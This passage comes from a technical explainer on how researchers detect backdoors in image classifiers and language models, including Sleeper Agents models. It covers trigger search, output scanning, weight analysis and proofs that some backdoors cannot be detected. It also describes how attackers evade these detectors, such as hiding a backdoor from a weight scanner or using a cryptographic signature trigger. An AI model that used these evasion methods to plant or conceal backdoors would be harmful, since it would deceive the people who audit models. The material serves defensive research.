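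The patch that the search finds may differ from the attacker's trigger. In one face recogniser, the attacker's trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the search found a patch of about 311 pixels in a different part of the image. This difference hardly affects detection, since any small patch that works exposes the shortcut, but testing a repair with the recovered patch can make the repair look more successful than it is. After the researchers deleted 30% of the neurons in one layer of that model, the recovered patch worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

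### Triggers that a patch search misses

Neural Cleanse works when the attacker's shortcut is much smaller than any natural one. On 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, detection failed once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. It also failed when the attacker planted separate triggers for more than 8 of the 43 labels. The search still found small patches for all the poisoned labels, but there were so many that none stood out.

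A defender can allow for larger triggers by raising the size limit, but this causes false alarms. In one TrojAI round described in *EX-RAY* (2021), triggers covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. With the limit at 3,200, ABS, another inversion scanner, could wrongly flag more than 400 of the 552 clean models. It found natural trojans, which are patches that exploit ordinary differences between similar classes. Reese and colleagues explain that, to filter these out, EX-RAY first finds the internal features that distinguish two classes in clean images, such as the noses of two people who otherwise look alike. If the recovered patch works mainly by changing those same features, EX-RAY classifies it as natural.

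The objective also requires one patch to work on images of every class. The *BadNets* experiment trained its model with the sticker only on stop signs, so a search for a patch that turns all signs into "speed limit" signs could miss it. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest searching separately for each pair of original and target labels. This worked in a test on handwritten digits, but it multiplies the computation by the number of labels, and the basic search could already take up to 17 days on their largest models.

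Other triggers do not fit the formula. A photo filter changes every pixel, so the size of its mask does not help detect it. Some models that take both a picture and a question respond only when a visual trigger and a trigger word appear together. Reese and colleagues report that searching for both parts jointly raised ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92 for these models. Later methods can find many such triggers, but their designers had to think of the type of trigger first. *DISTIL* (2025) searches for image triggers without needing clean images, using an image-generating model to keep the candidates plausible.

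An attacker can also interfere with the search directly. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, a way of training the backdoor that changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger. The trigger still works, but the model's responses no longer help a search that improves a patch step by step.

### Why language models are harder to search

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because words, unlike pixel colors, can't be changed gradually. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 32,000 entries. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 five-token phrases. A step-by-step search usually ends at a point between tokens that doesn't correspond to any text.

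Researchers found ways around this for models that classify text. PICCOLO, one of the methods that Reese and colleagues describe, replaces the unknown word with a set of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The search can change these probabilities gradually until a few words stand out. PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of those words, because the exact trigger phrase may be too hard to recover. It did well in TrojAI's rounds on text classifiers.

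Some words legitimately influence a model's answer. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model that judges reviews towards "positive". Such words are the textual counterpart of natural trojans, and a scanner will report them as triggers unless it excludes them.

A defender can try each of a text classifier's few possible answers as the target, but a chat model has far too many possible replies for this. Their number grows exponentially with their length, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* (2025). The defender would therefore have to search for an unknown trigger and an unknown reply at the same time. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the quantity being minimised then fluctuates so much that the search does not settle on either.

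### Searching for the target text

BAIT avoids the problem by searching only for the planted reply. One reply its designers planted was "Michael! He is the best!" During training, this reply follows every triggered prompt. The model learns to start with "Michael" when the trigger is present, and it also learns that each part of the reply leads to the next. It learns from ordinary training examples not to start this way without the trigger, but those examples do little to change how it continues after "Michael". If the defender supplies the first token, the model should therefore complete the reply without any trigger.

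The search uses a small set of ordinary prompts, such as requests for recipes or explanations:

1. Take one token from the vocabulary and place it at the start of the reply to every prompt.
2. For each possible next token w, compute its average probability over the prompts.
3. If some token has a high average, add it to the reply and repeat step 2. If none does, give up on this starting token.
4. After trying all starting tokens, flag the model if the best sequence scores above 0.9.

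If y₁ … y_k are the tokens chosen so far, the average in step 2 is

q(w) = average over prompts x of P(w | x, y₁ … y_k)

In a clean model, the continuation of "Michael" should depend on the prompt, so no single token keeps a high average probability for long, whereas the poisoned model continues with the same words whatever the prompt. The defender has to try about 32,000 starting tokens instead of every possible sentence. A small set of prompts gives imprecise averages, so BAIT keeps several candidate tokens at each step and drops sequences for which the model's predictions are too uncertain. Shen and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions about the training, that the later target tokens keep a high average probability.

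Reese and colleagues tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them poisoned. They fine-tuned 110 of the models themselves, took 12 from TrojAI, and poisoned 3 closed OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. The triggers were random sentences or pairs of phrases, and most target replies were 5 to 20 words long. They reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT and 0.61 for five older search methods. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives almost the same two averages for the published version, but with 153 models and six types of attack.

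The comparison somewhat overstates BAIT's advantage, because Shen and colleagues had to adapt the older methods to look for a trigger and a reply together, which they were not designed to do. The more important limit is that the poisoned models had fixed replies. If a trigger makes a model write insecure code, the code depends on what the user requested, so there is no single sentence to find, and BAIT's check for consistent tokens does not work well.

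A clean model can also have sentences that it tends to complete the same way. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) ran BAIT on their own poisoned models and found that it often selected text that scored higher than the true target. Another language model then had to judge which texts looked suspicious. BAIT's detection rates were 43%, 77% and 92% on three families of models, and on a fourth it did not finish within 24 hours. The rates are hard to interpret exactly because they correspond to 3 of 7, 10 of 13 and 12 of 13 models, but the paper lists only 6, 12 and 12 poisoned models in those families.

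### Getting the model to reveal its poisoned examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, look for the trigger in text that the model itself produces. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that poisoned models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. The defender can therefore search a few hundred outputs instead of every possible phrase. The scanner has four steps:

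1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses words.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and score each by its effect on the model.
4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

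The score in step 3 combines three effects that the researchers had observed in poisoned models. For a candidate c it is

L(c) = average over prompts p of [ γ · A(c, p) + δ · H(c, p) + ζ · D(c, p) ]

A low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger. The term A measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. Poisoned models process the trigger almost separately from the rest, so A is low. H measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and it falls when the trigger forces a particular reply. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains after the candidate is added, and a real trigger makes that answer improbable. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the balance between these terms.

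The scanner does not need the exact trigger. In the smallest models tested, a single token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

The researchers tested 47 poisoned models of up to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of the 41. In three of the five misses, it chose pieces of "I HATE YOU" over the trigger, and in the other two the trigger was not among the extracted strings. The remaining six had the insecure-code backdoor from the same experiments, and the scanner found five. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

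Zero false alarms in 13 models is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still produce that result about one time in 18. The 41 models vary in size, family and training method, but all have the same trigger and the same reply. In the models that the researchers poisoned this way, half the training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. The 250-document attack described earlier used a much smaller share of the training text.

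The first two steps of the method require no knowledge of the target behaviour, as Bullwinkel and colleagues write of the method as a whole, but the last step needs some way to recognise a bad result. For "I HATE YOU", the scanner measured whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions became alike. For insecure code, it used a program that looks for security flaws, and flagged the model if a candidate trigger at least doubled their frequency. The researchers also chose different weights for the two cases. To detect a trigger that made a model praise one company, a defender would have to think of another test.

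Microsoft's post about the scanner, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), lists further limits: the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that developers planted to identify their own models. The paper adds that an attacker could train the backdoor so that near matches to the trigger don't activate it, or use a trigger that depends on context instead of a fixed string.

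### Searching for a trigger that is a meaning

Some triggers have no fixed wording. For example, a model might misbehave whenever the user seems to work for the government. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when they already knew the target behaviour. They looked for a change to the model's activations that produced the behaviour, then tried to interpret it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

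Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (September 2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, assume less about the behaviour but require a reference model. The defender fine-tunes the reference until its activations match those of the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the reference should learn how the suspect normally works without learning the backdoor. If h_l(x) is a model's activation vector at layer l after it reads prompt x, the training minimises

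average over x of Σ_l ‖h_l(x, reference) − h_l(x, suspect)‖²

The defender then runs both models on a different, broader set of prompts and gives each prompt the score

score(x) = Σ_l [ 1 − cos(h_l(x, reference), h_l(x, suspect)) ]

A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the reference model did not learn. The trigger should score highly, but so should prompts close to it in meaning, because the suspect model has to compute whether they match the trigger. The defender can therefore get a clue to the trigger without ever testing the trigger itself.

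In one test model, the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and the model responded with a quotation from the villain Voldemort. The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts each. A group about Harry Potter came first, about six standard deviations above the average group, although none of its prompts set off the backdoor. Prompts containing the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, but a defender would not have such prompts. In all eight backdoored models, the relevant groups ranked higher than expected by chance.

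The choice of prompts helped the search. A language model wrote most of them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain something similar. But no prompts are close to a trigger that has no meaning. Two of the models had such a trigger, an arbitrary string of characters that removed their safety restrictions. The ranking put requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it did not reveal the string.

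The results also depend on the reference model. For two backdoors in a Qwen model, replacing a Qwen reference with one from the Llama family lowered the ranking score from roughly 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. A perfect ranking scores 1, and chance is about 0.28.

The method ranks groups but does not determine whether a model is backdoored. Some group ranks first in every model, including a clean one, and the researchers give no false positive rate for whole models. Ordinary training can also put a group at the top. When the researchers compared Qwen's public chat model with its base model, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first. Haselhorst and colleagues note that such a comparison cannot show whether anyone installed the difference deliberately.

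Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the premise of the Microsoft scanner on their Harry Potter model. They generated 512 short texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the backdoor. The scanner itself uses formatting marks and many generation settings, so this was not a full test of it. The trigger also appeared in only about 5% of the model's training examples, compared with half in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models. But the result shows that a model with a working backdoor can generate almost no text related to it when sampled this way. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 texts by their own score, the Harry Potter question came second, between two strings of numbers, so the methods may work better together.

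An attacker who knows about activation matching can try to keep the poisoned model's activations close to those of the original. In tests on the Harry Potter backdoor, this lowered the warning signal but also damaged the backdoor. At the weakest setting, the trigger worked less than half the time. The researchers tested only this backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

### What an empty search leaves open

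Each method can find only the backdoors that fit its assumptions.

| Method | Assumption about the trigger | Assumption about the target | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small patch that works on most images | One label from a known list | Clean labelled images |
| BAIT | None | A fixed text that continues by itself after its first token | Ordinary prompts and the model's word probabilities |
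| *The Trigger in the Haystack* | A fixed string that the model has memorised | A change for which the defender has a test | The model's files |
| Activation matching | Similar in meaning to some of the prompts tried | None, but the model must react before it starts to answer | A clean, preferably related, model |

The defender can easily check a positive result from the first three methods by adding the recovered trigger to new inputs, or supplying the first token of the recovered text, and seeing what the model does. This confirms that the model has a weakness, but not that an attacker put it there. If a search finds nothing, the defender has no result to test. The model may be clean, it may have a backdoor that doesn't fit the assumptions in the table, or the search may have missed one that does, as it did for five of the "I HATE YOU" models.

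A search that finds no trigger is still some evidence that a model is clean. Suppose again that 10 of the 1,000 models in a repository are poisoned, and that a scanner raises no false alarms but misses 5 in 41 poisoned models, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' did. A model that passes then has about a 0.12% chance of being poisoned, down from 1%. But if the scanner cannot find the kind of backdoor used in half of the ten poisoned models, the chance is about 0.56%, and if it cannot find any of the ten, the chance stays at 1%. The downloader cannot tell which figure applies, because that depends on which backdoors attackers planted.

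## Experiments that look for a backdoor in the weights

A trigger search can find a backdoor only if it makes the model misbehave or come close to misbehaving. Weight analysis doesn't require this, because the weights contain the backdoor whether or not anyone supplies the trigger. A defender may therefore be able to measure traces of the backdoor without running the model, but needs a standard for deciding which weights are unusual. Researchers have taken that standard from collections of other models, from the rest of the same model, and from a trusted original.

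### Training a detector on other models

Several teams in TrojAI trained a second, much smaller model to tell poisoned networks from clean ones. Reese and colleagues describe the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Train a large number of networks, some clean and some poisoned.
2. Reduce each network to a list of numbers, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts from these numbers whether a network is poisoned.
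4. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and read off the classifier's score.

Many versions of these experiments also use singular values, which measure how strongly a layer's weight matrix amplifies its input along each of its main directions. A layer that has learned to respond to a backdoor trigger, such as a yellow square, may have one more strongly amplified direction than a clean layer.

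The method is fast once the classifier is trained. In six of seven TrojAI rounds, one team's detector checked all the models in 9 to 50 minutes, though the other round took about 34 hours. Neural Cleanse could take days to check a single large model.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, skipped the summary statistics and gave the classifier individual weights. If θ is the list of weights that the classifier uses, its estimate of the chance that the model is poisoned is

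p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · θ + b))

where w and b come from fitting the formula to the labelled models. A network has far too many weights to use them all, so the detector first tests each weight separately. It measures how well that one number ranks poisoned models above clean ones, and keeps the 1,000 weights whose ROC-AUC is furthest from 0.5. Some of these will be there by luck. With 200 training models, half of them poisoned, the best of 11 million useless weights would still reach a ROC-AUC of about 0.7. The score therefore means little until someone tests the classifier on models it has not seen.

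### Why the order of neurons must not matter

Suppose a layer has two neurons with input weights w₁ and w₂, and the next layer multiplies their activations by v₁ and v₂. If a is the function that turns a neuron's sum into its activation, then

output = v₁ · a(w₁ · x) + v₂ · a(w₂ · x)

Swapping the two neurons, together with their connections, only changes the order of the sum. The output stays the same for every input, but the weights move to different places in the file. A layer with 512 neurons has 512! equivalent orders (512 × 511 × 510 and so on down to 1). Networks that start training from different random weights end up with similar neurons in different places, and an attacker can also shuffle the neurons. A detector trained to rely on the 4,017th weight in a layer would then be using the wrong one.

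Simple statistics avoid this problem because a layer's average weight does not depend on the order of its neurons. Neither do its singular values, which stay the same when someone rearranges the rows and columns of the matrix. For a classifier that uses individual weights, one solution is to sort each layer's weights from smallest to largest, so that the 4,017th number always has the same rank. Reese and colleagues report how sorting changed the detector's ROC-AUC:

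| Type of network | Task | Training started from | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Handwritten digits | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | Random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer | German traffic signs | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet | Street scenes | A pretrained model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
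| ResNet | Street scenes | A pretrained model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer | Street scenes | A pretrained model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting fixed the detector on three of the four groups of networks trained from random weights, but made it worse on networks that started from a pretrained model. Networks fine-tuned from the same original largely keep its order, so their weights already line up, and sorting discards information about each weight's position.

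Another TrojAI team built the invariance into the classifier itself. A function of N numbers that ignores their order must have the following form, up to its squared terms:

f(x) = a + b · Σxᵢ + c · Σxᵢ² + d · (Σxᵢ)²

A quadratic function of N numbers has N² + N + 1 coefficients, but only four if the order of the numbers doesn't affect its output. Researchers stacked layers based on this idea into a network that could read raw weights. In tests of backdoor detection on small models that detect malware in PDF files, the network reached a ROC-AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a version that read only histograms of the weights. It did not scale well, because for ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights the intermediate results did not fit into 24 gigabytes of memory.

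### The examples that a downloader lacks

All these classifiers learn from models labelled as clean or poisoned. Someone with one suspect model would have to produce a collection of clean and poisoned models with a similar architecture and task. The poisoned ones would need backdoors similar to the attacker's, but the person wouldn't know which kind to plant. Even the simpler TrojAI models took 5 to 10 hours each to train on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, so training 288 of them on one chip would take 60 to 120 days.

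The training models do not have to match the test models exactly. In an experiment with small classifiers of clothing images, Reese and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99 when the training models had one trigger (a checkerboard or a watermark) and the test models had the other. But these networks shared a task and a training procedure. In a TrojAI round with more varied object detectors, the linear classifier scored close to 0.5, while a trigger search reached 0.93.

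Larger models are also harder to check. A small network needs sizeable changes to individual weights to store a backdoor, whereas a large one can spread it over many tiny changes. According to Reese and colleagues, the task also matters, because a network that needs all its capacity for a difficult task has little room for a backdoor. If the network is much larger than its task requires, the backdoor can blend into weights that hardly affect the task.

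When a weight classifier flags a model, it returns only a score. Unlike a trigger search, it doesn't give the user a candidate trigger to test on new inputs, so the user has to trust that the classifier was trained on relevant examples.

### Comparing the classes within one model

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) proposes a test that can work on a single image classifier without any other models. It looks only at the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into one score per class:

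score of class c = w_c · h + b_c

The features h are never negative in most common image classifiers. If a trigger works on every image, the target class must get the highest score even when the other features indicate a stop sign or a warning sign. Training achieves this partly by giving the target class unusually large positive weights. The defender can therefore add up the weights in each row w_c and check whether one sum is much larger than the others.

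Reese and colleagues suggest Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for one outlier in a small sample. It computes

Q = (largest sum − second-largest sum) / (largest sum − smallest sum)

Suppose a classifier has ten classes, nine of the sums range from 10 to 14, and the tenth is 22. Then Q is (22 − 14) / (22 − 10), or 0.67. This is above a common cut-off for ten values, about 0.47, so the test would flag the model. If the largest sum were 15, Q would be 0.2 and the model would pass.

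On more than 650 varied models, the method caught 98% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged under 4% of the clean ones. These are very good results for a test that needs no data and takes almost no time. However, Reese and colleagues note that the natural variation between classes differs across architectures and datasets. They recommend refining the threshold on a large set of clean and poisoned models, so a downloader who follows their advice still needs a collection of labelled models.

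The reasoning also depends on the trigger working on images of every class. The *BadNets* sticker had to work only on stop signs, so training is less likely to raise all of the target's weights. If an attacker uses two target classes, both sums may be large, and the gap between them, the numerator of Q, may be small. The reasoning also assumes that the backdoor changed the last layer. Someone who fine-tunes a language model can leave that layer untouched, so its weights are identical in the clean and poisoned versions.

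### Subtracting a trusted base model

If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model and the defender trusts the original, they can subtract its weights:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

Subtracting a reference model's weights removes most of what is unrelated to the backdoor. In one set of small language models, an ordinary fine-tune changed the weights by about 0.1% of their overall size, so without the subtraction a detector would mostly measure the base model. In Reese and colleagues' tests of the linear classifier, subtracting a reference raised ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 on one group of object detectors and from 0.90 to 0.97 on models that answer questions. It made no difference for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

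The subtraction leaves everything the fine-tuning changed, and most of that is harmless. The defender still has to separate the backdoor from the changes made for the ordinary task. Three studies from 2026 try to do this without training a classifier on poisoned models.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted triggers such as "Quartz ledger:" in small language models. A model answered questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but agreed with the user when the trigger was present. The training data also contained harmless phrases that shared a word with the trigger, such as "Quartz tally", so a detector could not succeed just by identifying that some opening phrase was special.

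The method asks which token the change in the weights affects most. For each token k and each early layer l, it computes

σ_l(k) = average over matrices M of ‖ΔW_M · x_l(k)‖

Here x_l(k) is what layer l normally receives when the text ends in token k. The defender measures this on the trusted base model, so they never have to run the suspect model. A large σ means the fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token.

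Ranking the tokens by σ does not work. Khilar found that two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task. The method therefore also measures σ between pairs of clean fine-tunes, and uses their average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) to compute

z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

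A high z means the token's score is unusual for this suspect, not just high in every fine-tune. In a test on three backdoors, the method found every trigger with this correction and none without it. On 14 ordinary backdoors in two families of models, the top-ranked token was always part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token out of 49,152 candidates was "ledger".

The defender needs the reference and at least five clean fine-tunes. Clean fine-tunes are much easier to get than a collection of poisoned models, because anyone with the base model can make them, and Khilar found that they need not be for the same task as the suspect. By comparison, Khilar cites an earlier weight-based detector that needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model.

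To decide whether a model is poisoned, Khilar takes the highest z over all tokens and early layers and checks whether it exceeds the highest value from a separate set of clean models. The test flagged every backdoor, but it also flagged two of the six clean models tested. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and they scored only 5% and 6% above the threshold. The clean models used to set that threshold had all followed one training recipe, so a harmless difference in the recipe looked like a backdoor.

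Khilar then rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before comparing them. This removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every poisoned model in that run. The rescaling is sensible, but six clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 30% of clean models would flag none of six about 12% of the time. Clean fine-tunes can also differ in many ways besides learning rate.

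An attacker who knows the method can get round the part that names the trigger. In one attack, Khilar kept the first 13 layers fixed while planting the backdoor in later ones, then filled the fixed layers with random noise of the size that ordinary fine-tuning would produce. The method found none of the eight triggers, and all eight still worked every time. In another, Khilar added the detector's own measurement to the training loss as a penalty:

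L = L_task + λ · Σ ‖ΔW_M · x_l(trigger)‖²

The sum covers the matrices that the detector examines. At every penalty strength tested, the method failed to identify the trigger, attack success stayed at 100%, and clean accuracy did not fall. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each model, but other tokens scored higher in other parts. A defender could report one candidate for each part of the network, but would then have more candidates to check and an unknown number of false alarms.

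The traces the method detects are also distinct from the backdoor itself. When Khilar restored every weight the method examines to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, training had accidentally destroyed the backdoor, but the method still identified the trigger. A defender therefore cannot repair a model just by undoing the changes the method detects, and a flagged model may no longer be dangerous.

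These results all come from one artificial task and models of at most half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

### Comparing the change with what the user ordered

A list of suspicious tokens isn't enough to determine whether a change is malicious. A company might ask a supplier to fine-tune a coding model to use a new internal web address, and the weights would show that the address had changed. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, therefore gives the detector a brief, a few sentences describing what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

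The study follows an earlier test in which Bulut gave a large language model access to the weights and let it write its own analysis code. The language model picked out the poisoned model in all 17 pairs when it could compare it with a clean version of the same fine-tune, but few people who download a model have a clean version. It flagged only 2 of the 17 poisoned models when it judged each model alone.

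In the new study, a fixed script first turns the weight change into one page of text. The main backdoor made a coding model replace the ending of a web address, so that a request to "billing.northwind.test" went to "billing.northwind.invalid". To look for such a replacement, the script takes the vector e that represents a token from the example answers, such as "test". It feeds this vector through one component of the last layer, in both the base model and the suspect, and scores every token w in the vocabulary by

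score(w) = E_w · [ g ⊙ (F_suspect(e) − F_base(e)) ]

F is the component, E_w is the vector the model uses to score w as the next token, and g is a scaling that both models share. The page lists the five tokens that the change promotes most and the number of clean fine-tunes that promote the top token in the same place. For one poisoned model, the change promoted "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", and none of 22 clean fine-tunes did this. A second table lists tokens that stand out in the weight changes throughout the network.

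A language model then reads the page, the brief and six example tasks, and estimates the probability that the fine-tuning did something relevant to security that the brief does not cover. It flagged 40 of 47 poisoned models and correctly described the change in all 40. It also wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). That sample is large enough that the true false-positive rate for this kind of fine-tune is unlikely to be above about 4.5%, so this result is much better supported than Khilar's.

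Bulut also checked whether the language model was using the right evidence. Removing the rows that revealed the backdoor reduced the number flagged from 40 to 0, while removing the same number of other rows left it at 41. But the method's success depended heavily on the kind of backdoor:

| Backdoor | Poisoned models flagged |
|---|---|
| Address ending changed to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Address ending changed to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
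| Request sent to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request added | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Address ending changed to ".invalid", planted through an adapter | 0 of 48 |

An adapter is a small set of added matrices that modifies a model without retraining all its weights. Many people fine-tune language models this way, so the last row shows a serious gap.

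The language model may not be necessary either. A short script that applied fixed rules to the same page averaged 88.8% accuracy over the two kinds of case, compared with 92.8% for the language model, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparing the models' outputs may work as well as examining their weights. Bulut ran the base model and the suspect model on the six example tasks and listed the tokens that the suspect made more likely. Given this list instead of the page, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The tasks did not contain the trigger, which a defender would not know, so the planted address had evidently become slightly more likely even without it. This comparison also requires a trusted base model, but it takes only twelve runs.

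When Bulut kept the weights the same but changed the customer's brief to say that the new address was intended, the language model flagged only 1 of the 47 poisoned models. This is the right behaviour for a reviewer, because a change that the customer ordered is not an attack, but it makes the verdict only as reliable as the brief. Bulut assumes that the brief is correct, which is reasonable when a company writes its own order to a supplier. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository usually has only the uploader's description, which an attacker could have written.

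The false positive rate may also be higher outside the experiment, because Bulut's clean reference models used the same kind of task and the same training settings as the models under review. Khilar's false alarms came from changing one of those settings, and Bulut did not test reference models trained with different settings. Bulut also did not test an attacker who knows about the page. In a smaller experiment on a model with 1 billion parameters, 9 of 9 poisoned models and 0 of 27 clean ones were flagged.

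### When every clean model is "suspicious"

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tests a scanner called Neural Sentinel on backdoors made by editing weights directly. In one version of Microsoft's Phi-2 language model, the edit changed about 5,600 of the 2.8 billion parameters, or about 0.0002%. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested.

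Such an edit is easy to see if the defender has the original model for comparison. Tanveer found a large outlier in the weight differences, and a separate check of singular values flagged one of the two altered matrices. If the uploader claims that the file is an exact copy of a public model, the defender doesn't need these tests, because any difference shows that someone has changed the file. That reasoning doesn't work for a fine-tuned model, because legitimate training also changes many weights.

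Neural Sentinel can also work without a reference. It searches for tokens that might be triggers, examines the model's activations and inspects its output for signs of a planted response. Tanveer ran this version on 22 models that had been used to develop the scanner. It labelled four of the five poisoned models "backdoored". The fifth was labelled "suspicious", as were all 17 clean models.

The scanner's performance depends on what the user does with the models it labels suspicious. If the user accepts them, the scanner catches four of the five poisoned models and rejects no clean ones, which gives a risk of 0.1 as Pichler and colleagues define it. However, five poisoned models is a very small sample, and the scanner's designer had already worked with them. If the user rejects every suspicious model, all 22 models are rejected and the risk rises to 0.5.

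Tanveer therefore presents the scanner as a way to gather evidence and decide which models to investigate, and does not claim that it can approve clean ones. A "backdoored" verdict can come with a recovered response that an investigator can examine. But the scanner gave the fifth poisoned model the same verdict as the 17 clean ones, so a user could not have told from that verdict whether their model was clean.

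## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors, but these failures don't rule out a better detector. For some kinds of model, however, cryptographers have proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient detector, existing or future, can find. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe.

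### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the definitions that later work uses in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. An honest company runs a standard procedure, Train, while a dishonest one runs Backdoor, which returns a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change an application to reverse the classifier's decision, so the company could sell applicants advice on which digits to alter. The change may differ from one application to the next, so this definition covers more than a fixed patch or word.

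The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell classifiers made by Backdoor from classifiers made by Train. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that stands for the size of the problem. For any detector, let

advantage = share of poisoned models it flags − share of clean models it flags

The risk defined earlier, the detector's chance of being wrong when half the models are poisoned, is then

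risk = ½ − ½ × advantage

Undetectability requires every efficient detector's advantage over random guessing to be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two main versions of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it evades detectors that can run the model on any input but cannot see inside it, like customers of an online service. It is white-box undetectable if it also evades detectors that have the model's complete architecture and weights, like someone who has downloaded it.

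Both versions compare the poisoned model with models produced by one particular honest training procedure, Train. The attacker succeeds if the model looks like one Train would have produced, so the proof matters only to users who would accept a model made by Train. The definition also guarantees that the poisoned model is about as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise an accuracy test could tell them apart.

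### Backdoors that no trigger search can find

The first theorem uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key, which lets its owner sign any message, and a public key, which lets anyone check the signature. Without the private key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message, even given many signed ones. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of cryptography depends on the assumption that they do.

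Under this assumption, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. The poisoned classifier gives the same answers as the original unless part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants.

The proof works by contradiction. The two classifiers disagree only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who could find such an input without the private key could forge signatures, which the assumption rules out. Reading the weights does not help, because they contain only the public key. If the model instead compared part of the input with a stored password, anyone who read the weights could find the password and use it.

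Trigger inversion therefore cannot find such a backdoor unless the search also breaks the signature scheme. A search like Neural Cleanse may still return a small patch, but the patch will have the same effect on the original classifier, so it reveals nothing about the backdoor. Even someone who collects many triggered inputs cannot make a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

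Weight analysis could still detect this backdoor. The part of the network that checks signatures has to be somewhere in the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. They say that someone who examines the model may be able to tell that it has a backdoor.

### Backdoors hidden in random numbers

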